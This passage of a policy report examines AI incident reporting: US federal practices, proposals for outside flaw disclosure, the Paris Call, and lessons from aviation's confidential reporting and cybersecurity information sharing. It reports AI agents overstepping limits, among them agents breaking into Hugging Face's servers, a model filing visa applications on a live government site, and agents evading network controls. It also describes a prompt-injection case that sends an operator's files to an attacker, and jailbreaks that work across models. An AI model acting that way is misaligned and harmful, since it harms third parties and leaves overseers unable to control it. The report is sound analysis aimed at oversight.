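A company should notify the organisations whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the Modal customer whose application the agents had used. The company should give the affected organisations' security teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with other developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. For example, a contractor that had accidentally connected one developer's test machines to the internet could then check the machines it ran for other developers.

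Legal duties to report to the government come first, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. The agencies want the voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which system it compromised.

CISA's ordinary reporting form would not capture this well. The updated version asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. An agent breaking into a server might count as hacking, but an agent filing a visa application doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

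Neither NIST nor the NSA regulates AI developers, but a frank report to them could still be used in a lawsuit. National Law Review notes that the agencies do not discuss legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It suggests that companies have lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate. That may be sensible for the company, but it could make the report the government receives shorter and vaguer.

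The practices may also become less voluntary. National Law Review expects them to serve as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A company that restarted its agents without checking its monitors might then have to explain that decision to a court. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would go further and require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

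### Flaws that outsiders find

The federal practices start from events that happened or nearly happened, and mostly rely on the company to notice them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on people outside the company who discover problems with a model. The paper uses "flaw" broadly, for conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or violate a policy. A researcher who gets a chatbot to repeat private details from its training data has found a flaw, even if no agent was involved and nothing has gone wrong in the real world.

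The first proposal is a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and version, describe the problem and the policy it breaches, and help the developer reproduce the problem. Reproduction is harder than with most software bugs, because a prompt that triggers a problem once may fail to trigger it the next nine times. Researchers would also follow agreed rules for testing.

Developers would in turn set up disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security holes. They would also offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have broken the company's terms of service to do so, and without a safe harbour has a reason not to report it.

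The last proposal, from Longpre and colleagues, is a coordination centre for flaws that several developers share, such as a jailbreak that works on many models. The centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Each developer could then test its own models and prepare a fix before publication, as in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

Such a centre could reach developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, including small ones that researchers might not think to contact. It would also hold a large collection of working attacks, which thieves would want to steal. Someone would have to decide who receives dangerous reports, since a technique for getting weapons advice out of a model should not go to everyone who claims to be a developer. These problems seem manageable, but a shared mailbox would not be enough to handle them.

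Companies have adopted parts of the plan since 2025. Anthropic, for example, has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The Forum's rating framework gives companies a common severity scale but no common report form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's findings suggest that most large developers still have no concrete channel for reporting jailbreaks.

The government has done less. The October practices advise companies to create channels for outsiders to report control incidents and for affected parties to send information, but a researcher's report of a new jailbreak fits neither. Participants in NIST's May workshop recommended common reporting formats and better-coordinated sharing, and NIST plans a "community of interest" to exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk. These steps still fall short of an organisation that would take one flaw report and send it to every affected developer.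 The Forum comes closest to that role, but only for its members.

### Five events, classified

The difference between these approaches is easier to see with examples. The first event below is real, and the others are simplified cases.

| Event | Control incident? | Control near miss? | Flaw? | Most useful recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model files visa applications on a live website | Very likely | No, because it went further | Yes, in the model or its containment | State Department, NIST and NSA |
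| A malicious web page hijacks an agent | Not if the agent only obeyed the attacker | Probably not | Yes | Affected parties, the developer, CISA |
| One jailbreak works on several models | No | No | Yes, in each model | Every affected developer |
| A network boundary stops an agent | Only if it got past another control first | Often | Possibly | NIST and NSA, if the risk was real |
| A test reveals dangerous biological knowledge | No | No | Only if safeguards should have blocked the answers | Government testers, other frontier developers |

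Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and they easily meet most of the definition. Anthropic had told the model to use a practice form, no attacker was involved, and the agencies list contact with outsiders as an example. Significance is the doubtful element, because the applications were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them. Twenty filings on a government website seem significant enough. A company that found only the application from May might have decided it was not significant, and would then have missed a warning about the 19 that followed.

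In the second case, an agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the operator's files to an outside address, and the agent follows it. This is a cybersecurity incident for the operator, and the agent's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is a flaw that its developer needs to know about. The event is a possible control incident only if the agent did something harmful that the attacker had not asked for. To determine that, investigators would need the text of the page, which the attacker may have removed by then.

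In the jailbreak case, a person gives the instruction and the model wrongly complies, so no agent has left its limits. If someone uses the jailbreak to direct an agent, the agencies would presumably still treat the agent's actions as instructed by an adversary. The October practices therefore offer little help with this case, although Michael's planned reporting process would cover jailbreaks and the Forum's agreement covers the serious ones. Longpre and colleagues' proposal fits the case best, because the main difficulty is reaching every developer whose model has the same weakness.

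The case of the agent at its network boundary requires the most judgement. Suppose the agent tries to download a file from a forbidden site and the company's gateway blocks the request. The control worked, so the agent did not compromise it. A single blocked download may not be a near miss either, since agents will often request things they cannot have. If the agent tried 50 different routes, or an engineer later found one that would have worked, the company should treat the event as a near miss. If the agent first stole a password to reach the gateway, it had already defeated one control, so the event is a control incident even though nothing left the company's network.

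In the last case, a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can competently guide someone through making a dangerous virus. The model did what the testers asked, and it may have no flaw if the developer has not yet added the safeguards that would block such answers. The company would therefore have no control incident or near miss to report, even though this could easily be the most dangerous of the five discoveries. The government might still hear about it through voluntary testing before release, and the Forum's members could share it as a capability of concern.

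NIST may eventually cover some of what the October practices leave out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, lists an update of the agency's general incident-response guidelines as future work. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The second part could cover a criminal's use of the jailbreak or the chatbot's bad medical advice. It probably still wouldn't cover the virus test, because the model worked correctly and nobody misused it.

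## The Paris Call and earlier international pledges

Under the federal practices of October 2026, reports go to American agencies, but incidents often cross borders. The Medicare case, for instance, involved an American developer and an Australian public service. Since 2023, governments and companies have made international pledges about sharing such information. The most recent is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026.

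### Hiroshima and Seoul

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. One of its 11 actions asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments, civil society and academics. The code suggests sharing evaluation reports and information on safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Seven companies had promised the White House much the same three months earlier. The G7 code does not set a deadline either.

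In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, including how they share information, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework does not collect incident reports. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The answers help outsiders compare policies, but a company could describe a procedure for reporting incidents without ever having used it.

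The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate", but they did not promise to report individual incidents.

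Most of the largest signatories have published a framework, so anyone can check that part of the pledge. There is much less evidence that they share information privately with governments. Eighteen months after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute found nothing from OpenAI or Meta comparable to Anthropic's promise to notify the government in certain cases, though those two companies may have briefed officials privately.

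### What the signatories promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. In a post reproduced in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), he then announced that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The French presidency's communiqué, relayed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), also describes a commitment to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents.

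The declaration itself is more cautious. The Dutch government published the full text as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and its passage on reporting uses several verbs of very different strength:

| Wording | Who is speaking | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are committed to" | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | Nothing specific |
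| "is essential" | All signatories | Deploying rapid alert systems | Nothing, and nobody has the task of deploying them |
| "recognize the value of strengthening" | All signatories | Existing reporting arrangements, so as to agree on incident classification and share timely information | Agreement that this would be useful |
| "[recognize the value] of exploring whether" | All signatories | A possible cooperation mechanism and its scope | Agreement that the question is worth studying |
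| "commit to offer" | Policy makers only | Secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers | Setting up the channels |

A company could satisfy the general commitment in the first row by continuing whatever sharing it already does. The third row contains the steps that would change its behaviour, but the verb there is much weaker. A developer can recognise the value of telling a government about an incident and still decide not to tell it. The signatories did not promise to explore a cooperation mechanism, although the French communiqué says they will study one.

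The drafters used firmer language in other parts of the declaration, where the signatories allowed it. The signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers also "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. Disclosing known risks might reveal some flaws, but a company could warn that its agents sometimes get around network restrictions without reporting a specific incident.

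### Control incidents and precursor signals

According to the declaration, the information worth sharing concerns "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". The declaration does not define any of these terms. The Paris signatories probably used "control incident" much as the US guidance of October does, to mean an agent breaking its operator's limits without being instructed to. Read literally, "cyber incidents" would include a ransomware attack that did not involve AI, but the signatories are unlikely to have intended this, since the declaration is about frontier models.

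A precursor signal is a sign that something harmful may follow, and "material" presumably rules out trivial ones. The alerts at OpenAI on 27 June and 5 July would be good examples, since they came before the agents reached Hugging Face. A test showing that an unreleased model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus could also qualify, although it falls outside the US guidance. The word "other" suggests that the drafters see the incidents themselves as warnings of worse to come.

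The Paris wording therefore covers far more than the laws in California and the EU, where reporting duties mostly depend on harm. Countries and companies may have found the broad wording easier to agree on because reporting is voluntary. If the same sentence imposed a legal duty, companies would want to know how strong a signal had to be before they were required to report it.

The signatories have in mind exchanges between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. The pledge could add most to exchanges between governments, because so few channels for them exist. The passage leaves out the general public and the owners of systems that an agent enters or misuses, such as the Philadelphia police.

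### The details still missing

France and Canada have both signed the declaration, but it does not specify which government a French developer should notify if it discovers that its agent has broken into a Canadian hospital's server. The declaration also contains no deadline beyond the word "timely" and no common form, so the company would have to decide how soon to write and what to include. EU law might separately require the company to notify the AI Office.

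The declaration also doesn't require the report to be kept confidential. If the company told French officials, they could pass the information to Canada, but nothing in the text would stop either government from publishing it or using it against the company. The declaration sets no penalty for not reporting. But the signatories want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements, which could supply some of these details, because many countries already have an office that receives reports of cyberattacks.

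Confidentiality appears only in the promise to whistleblowers. Governments commit to giving employees and others with good reason to worry about systemic risks a safe way to report them, with protection from legal action and workplace reprisals. This could bring out incidents that a company has recorded but chosen not to disclose. For reporting inside a company, developers only "recognize the importance" of transparent reporting lines that protect their researchers.

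The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, did not sign, so the governments that made the promise are not the ones best placed to keep it. An engineer in San Francisco might be able to send a warning to a French office, but France could do little if the engineer's employer fired them for it. California's SB 53 does protect some employees who report catastrophic risks. The term "systemic risks" may also be too narrow to cover the ordinary cases of 2026. For example, an employee who knew about the false tip to the Philadelphia police could not be sure that it qualified.

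### Who signed

The official lists disagree. The Canadian list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one accompanies the text quoted above:

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
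| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The later Dutch list may have confused the meeting's participants with the signatories. Its nine governments are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders, according to ABC Color, took part in the meeting. The Canadian page describes its own list as "being updated", but the Dutch list may not be the corrected version.

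According to the Arabic-language site Elbalad News, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the country had decided not to sign because no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, also reports that Japan did not sign. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call, but this does not establish that Britain signed. Stanciuc still counted six governments and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. Six is the best-supported number of governments for that date, with Britain and Sierra Leone unconfirmed.

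The company lists differ only over Sakana AI, a developer based in Tokyo. If the Canadian list is right, Sakana endorsed a declaration that the Japanese government declined to sign. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed the declaration four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Several of the other signatories are much smaller than OpenAI and may have joined for different reasons.

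US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc notes that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Amazon and xAI are also missing from both official lists, even though all four companies had accepted the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that signed in Paris and also belong to both the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the White House accord. Of the G7 countries, which wrote the Hiroshima code, only Canada and France appear on both lists.

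The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to the newspaper Al Bayan, although the EU's AI Office already receives reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. France, Finland and the Netherlands are EU members and could take the work on classification to Brussels. If they don't, the signatories' definitions could conflict with the ones European regulators already use.

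### Criticism, and the case for classification first

The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The lack of limits also affects reporting. If a company warned the other signatories that its model could carry out a serious cyberattack, there would be no agreed point at which the company had to stop training or delay a release, and each signatory would have to decide for itself what the warning meant.

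Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content, but he told Global News that it will never work "if there are no people to do the follow-ups". He wants regulators to do that job and argues that voluntary standards have already failed. The Hiroshima and Seoul pledges partly support his argument, because years later the public evidence is mainly companies' descriptions of their own policies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the new commitments, or how effective they can be without the United States and China.

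There is a reasonable argument for agreeing on a classification before making reporting compulsory. A law must specify which events developers have to report, and existing definitions differ on whether to count events that cause no harm. If each country writes its own definition into law, a developer may have to report one event in several incompatible ways, and governments still won't be able to compare the reports. A poor definition is also hard to correct once it is law, as California discovered after the Hugging Face breach. Kihara gave a similarly cautious reason for not signing, although the passage on reporting settles so little in advance that his government may have been more worried about other parts of the declaration.

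The argument is strongest for international statistics and for deciding which events deserve a joint response, but it is a much weaker reason to postpone every duty. A company does not need an agreed severity scale to tell a hospital that an agent has entered the hospital's server, and governments could name an office to receive reports while experts are still debating definitions. Early reports would also help those experts, because events are hard to classify until someone has described them. Most importantly, the signatories have no deadline for finishing the classification, so a promise to regulate afterwards could postpone regulation indefinitely.

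On 30 November Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency next year to seek another agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it, including that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two most important governments missing from the Paris Call. "Quick" is no more precise than "timely", but Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

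## Aviation: confidential reports to a neutral agency

The Paris declaration does not specify who should receive a report about an AI incident or what the recipient may do with it. The United States settled both questions for aviation in the 1970s, after a crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach while it was still 44 miles away, and the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes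 a misunderstanding in which the crew expected the controller to mention any altitude limit, while the controller had left it to the crew to stay clear of the ground.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started an internal anonymous reporting programme, so the pilots reported the incident and the airline warned its other crews. The warning also reached the FAA, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), but there was no established way to pass it on to other airlines. Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, told the pilots' association AOPA that the FAA had said it "didn't know what to do with the information" (AOPA's *Secret is safe*).

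The crash investigators found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms, and they listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing cause. Either a channel between airlines or earlier action by the FAA might have prevented the crash of Flight 514.

### Why the reports went to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme. It promised not to discipline people who reported their mistakes, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Six months later, according to AOPA, the programme had received no reports.

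In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed the later system for 16 years, attributes the problem to distrust. He observes that people hesitate to describe their errors to an authority that can punish them, even if it promises not to. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that a reporting system would work only if someone else received the reports. It suggested NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which studied human error and had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

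The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and provides the legal protection, while NASA receives the reports, removes the names and analyses what is left. A committee from across the industry advises NASA. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* gives the committee's members much of the credit for persuading pilots and their unions to use the system.

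The FAA's failed programme is informative because it had already offered generous immunity. It ran for less than a year, so some pilots may not have heard of it. Still, the main change in 1976 was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, and NASA was soon getting about 400 a month.

### From report to alert

Anyone may report to ASRS, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. Reports need not involve a broken rule, and according to AOPA, about 42% don't. Reporters who want protection from a penalty have 10 days to file.

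Each form has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns an accident or a crime, because those go to other agencies. Two analysts then read each remaining report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look for urgent hazards, group reports about the same event and sometimes phone the reporter for details.

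When the analysts have finished, NASA returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp and keeps no copy. It also removes the names of other people and companies, replaces airport codes with the fictional "ZZZ", and then destroys the original report. The FAA's current circular on the programme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

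If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could have trouble seeing in bad weather. NASA cannot order repairs. Its analysts are also not allowed to check a reporter's story with other people, so the recipient still has to investigate the alleged hazard.

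About 7% of reports go into a public database, and NASA publishes excerpts from some in a monthly newsletter. This feedback gives people a reason to keep reporting. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Two public databases of AI incidents held 905 and 657 entries in May 2024, fewer in total than the number of reports ASRS received in an average week of 2023. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that both databases accept voluntary reports from anyone but offer no incentive to report.

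### Two kinds of protection

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes (CustomsMobile, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*). The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA who sent a report.

The FAA may still learn about the same event in another way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. In that case the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

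- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person proves that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.

Reports of accidents and crimes lose both kinds of protection. NASA forwards them with the names attached, sending both to the FAA, accident reports also to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and crime reports also to the Justice Department. The FAA can punish a pilot who deliberately broke a rule without committing a crime, but it has to prove its case without the report.

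"Inadvertent" can also cover less than a pilot expects. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but was not inadvertent either, so reporting did not spare the pilot a penalty.

The waiver of penalties is also weaker in law, because it appears in a circular that by its own terms does not have the force of law, while the ban on using reports is a regulation. The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have one. Reynard believed the broader version would eventually have ended the programme, because the public also expected the FAA to enforce its rules. He thought a system could possibly succeed without a waiver, but not without the ban on using reports.

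The November 2026 proposal to limit AI companies' liability left open whether it would only protect their reports or also excuse the conduct described in them. The FAA protects nearly every report but excuses only inadvertent violations.

The last condition would also help with late discovery. A 10-day limit that starts when someone should have noticed the problem gives less advantage to those who don't look. If regulators had applied it to the OpenAI alert of 27 June, the company would have had until 7 July to report, four days before its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could have disputed what it should have concluded from the alert, but it would have had to explain why it did not investigate further.

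### Accidents and the NTSB

ASRS was meant to supplement compulsory reporting. Under separate federal regulations, an aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately if someone dies or suffers serious injury, or if the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The operator must also give immediate notice of some events in which nobody is hurt, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. The operator must preserve the wreckage and recordings and, after an accident, file a written report within 10 days.

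The first notice only has to report that something happened. Finding the cause can take much longer. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, the NTSB took until June 2025 to complete its investigation, which found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Separating the first notice from the investigation answers much of the Frontier Model Forum's objection that early deadlines produce hasty analysis.

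The NTSB launched 242 domestic investigations in 2025. It is independent of the FAA and can only recommend changes, so it has no regulations of its own to defend. That independence mattered after the TWA 514 crash, when the investigators criticised the FAA as well as the crew. They made 14 recommendations, and the FAA later required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

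GovAI has called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents, which would be a similar arrangement. The NTSB relies on manufacturers for technical help, much as METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. But the NTSB decides what to investigate, whereas OpenAI set the limits of the outside review.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites the aviation-law scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU's AI Act should separate reporting from liability and create independent investigators. The paper adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. European aviation law also shows that reporting can be compulsory and still protect people. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, requires the removal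 of identifying details and generally spares people punishment for honest mistakes. So developers can reasonably ask for protection, but their need for it is a weak argument against a duty to report.

### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The number of ASRS reports does not measure how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to report. Their choice depends on whether they know about the system, how serious the event seemed and whether they fear a penalty. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine trends, although it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

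A fall in reports does not necessarily mean that flying has become safer. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because airlines cancelled much of their schedule during the pandemic and there were fewer flights to report on. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In a related programme, reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter and business aviation, suggests that safety may have improved, but that people may also have reported less.

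Individual reports can be wrong too. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure.

To estimate a true rate, researchers need either a random sample of flights or pilots, or automatic records of every flight, which many airlines have. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains the need for random sampling. Under a rule summarised by the US Department of Transportation, airlines with an approved flight-data programme must give the FAA aggregate data. In return, the FAA will not use the data against the airline or its staff, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

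AI developers could do something similar, for example by reporting how many test runs they did and how many involved an agent trying to get past a network restriction. Officials could then tell whether incidents were becoming more common or companies were just running more tests. A simple count of voluntary reports can make the most careful company look the worst. OpenAI's tally of more than 80 incidents could reflect more testing, a more thorough search or weaker controls than its rivals have.

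It is also hard to say how many lives ASRS has saved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats the common view that shared incident databases account for much of aviation's progress. Reynard thought it reasonable to believe ASRS had prevented accidents, but conceded that nobody can document an event that did not happen. The ground-warning equipment required after TWA 514 also deserves credit. The FAA says this equipment and its successor helped cut the rate of crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

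### Pilots and companies as reporters

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reports. But ASRS protects individuals, whereas the AI reporting laws in California and Europe require companies to report. An AI incident reporting system modelled directly on ASRS would take reports from engineers. Under such a system, when OpenAI's on-call team advised that the suspicious test run in June could continue, a colleague who disagreed could have warned an outside agency without the company's approval.

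An AI engineer who filed a report would be harder to protect than a pilot. A description of a missed approach could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but perhaps only a dozen people would know about a particular test run. Employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements, so a law would have to let them report.

Companies would also be hard to disguise. If a report described a research model filing visa applications, other developers might soon guess which company had sent it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough to contain several reports each. This would help hide the source but remove much of the detail that other developers could learn from.

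Aviation has a separate arrangement for companies, which is a closer match to AI developers reporting to governments. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), an airline or manufacturer can report its own apparent violations to the regulator. The FAA forgoes a fine if the company found the violation itself, disclosed it promptly and took prompt action to correct it. The company gives up its anonymity, and it cannot use the programme for defects it already has a duty to report.

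AI developers would gain less from such a deal now. The United States has few federal AI safety rules for them to violate, so a federal agency would have few fines to waive. Developers worry more about lawsuits such as California's, which a deal with a federal agency would not prevent.

### Many similar aircraft, a few changing models

United's warning would have been useful to TWA because both airlines flew the same approach from similar charts. Aviation also changes slowly, so a lesson about an aircraft type or an airport can stay useful for years. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so a detailed report about one model's odd behaviour could be out of date before anyone has analysed it. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards also may not work on another's.

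Lessons about the systems around a model last longer than lessons about the model itself. Any developer could repeat the mistake that connected Anthropic's test environments to the internet, whichever model it was testing. Participants in an AI reporting system would therefore probably learn most from reports about test environments, permissions and monitoring.

ASRS also depends on receiving many reports, because reports that look trivial separately can together reveal a serious problem. The few frontier developers may file too few reports to reveal such patterns, though each report would be easier to investigate properly. Including the many businesses that use AI agents would produce more reports, but they would vary much more. *From Incidents to Insights* identifies this variety as a weakness of existing AI incident databases, which cover many industries and have no investigators like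 aviation's.

### Who could play NASA's part

NIST is the nearest American equivalent for AI. It does not regulate AI developers, and the October guidance already asks companies to report to it. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, and Emil Michael has threatened to use those against uncooperative companies. No regulation like 14 CFR 91.25 prevents the government from using a voluntary report to NIST against the company that sent it. NIST could become a trusted recipient, but it would need such a rule in writing as well as a good reputation.

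The reporting process that Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force looks more like the FAA's failed programme of 1975, because the official who wants the reports can also help punish the companies that send them. His threat may produce reports of events the government would probably discover anyway, but it is less likely to produce candid accounts of near misses that only the company knows about.

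The Frontier Model Forum is independent of the government, but its members are the companies that would be reporting. NASA calls systems that exclude outsiders "closed", and warns that organisations may suppress information that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A jailbreak warning shared among the Forum's six members would also not reach companies outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI, unless a member passed it on, just as United's warning went only to its own pilots.

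NASA itself could conceivably run a reporting system for AI. It already runs one for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration, so it has experience outside aviation. It would need to hire AI specialists and win the trust of a different workforce, and nothing suggests that the government is considering this.

### Agreed procedures

A pilot usually knows which altitude the controller assigned and can tell when the aircraft has left it. The limits on an AI agent are often implicit, and companies have not yet agreed on which breaches are significant, so reports about agents will be harder to compare than pilots' reports.

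But aviation's procedures were still incomplete when ASRS began. The TWA crew and the controller had understood a clearance differently, and AOPA credits ASRS with helping to show that controllers needed clearer wording. Before clearing pilots for an approach, controllers now tell them which altitude to maintain. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule that bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. This history weakens the argument that governments must agree on a classification of AI incidents before they collect reports. An early system could accept plain descriptions, as ASRS does, and let analysts develop the categories.

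### Dangerous details

NASA can publish a report about a confusing taxiway sign without helping anyone cause a crash, but a working jailbreak for weapons advice remains dangerous after names are removed because others can still use the technique. Reports about a model's capabilities could also reveal trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* compares this with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that still has no formal system for checking compliance, and warns that companies afraid of exposing intellectual property may under-report.

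An AI version of ASRS would therefore have to restrict access to its reports, as would the coordination centre for flaws that Longpre and colleagues propose. The AI agency could still publish a general description of a problem once developers had fixed it. The public would not see every report, but most ASRS reports never reach the public database either. NASA selects reports for that database by their usefulness, while an AI agency would also have to judge whether publishing a report could help an attacker.

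## Cybersecurity: shared threat data and mandatory reports

Computer security specialists have long had to warn people without helping attackers, because a description of an unrepaired software flaw is useful to defenders and attackers alike. American companies have three separate systems for this. They exchange signs of attacks with one another and the government, and they report flaws privately to the software's maker. Under a law that is not yet in effect, many will also have to tell the government when someone breaks into their networks.

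### How companies share signs of an attack

Companies in the same industry can warn each other about cyberattacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The US government began encouraging industries to form these centres in 1998. If a criminal emails a malicious file to a bank's staff, for example, the bank can send its ISAC details such as the sender's internet address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The ISAC forwards them to other banks, without the first bank's name if it prefers, and those banks can set their filters to block the file before anyone opens it.

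The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange threat data. It covers "cyber threat indicators", details that help identify an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", such as a filter rule that blocks a malicious file. Sharing is voluntary. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Act does not let federal agencies demand indicators or make a contract depend on them, and a company is not liable for choosing not to take part.

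The protections below come mainly from Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's note, and the statutory text on govinfo, the government's publishing site:

| Protection | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Blocks lawsuits over sharing indicators or monitoring one's own network for threats | The company must meet the Act's conditions |
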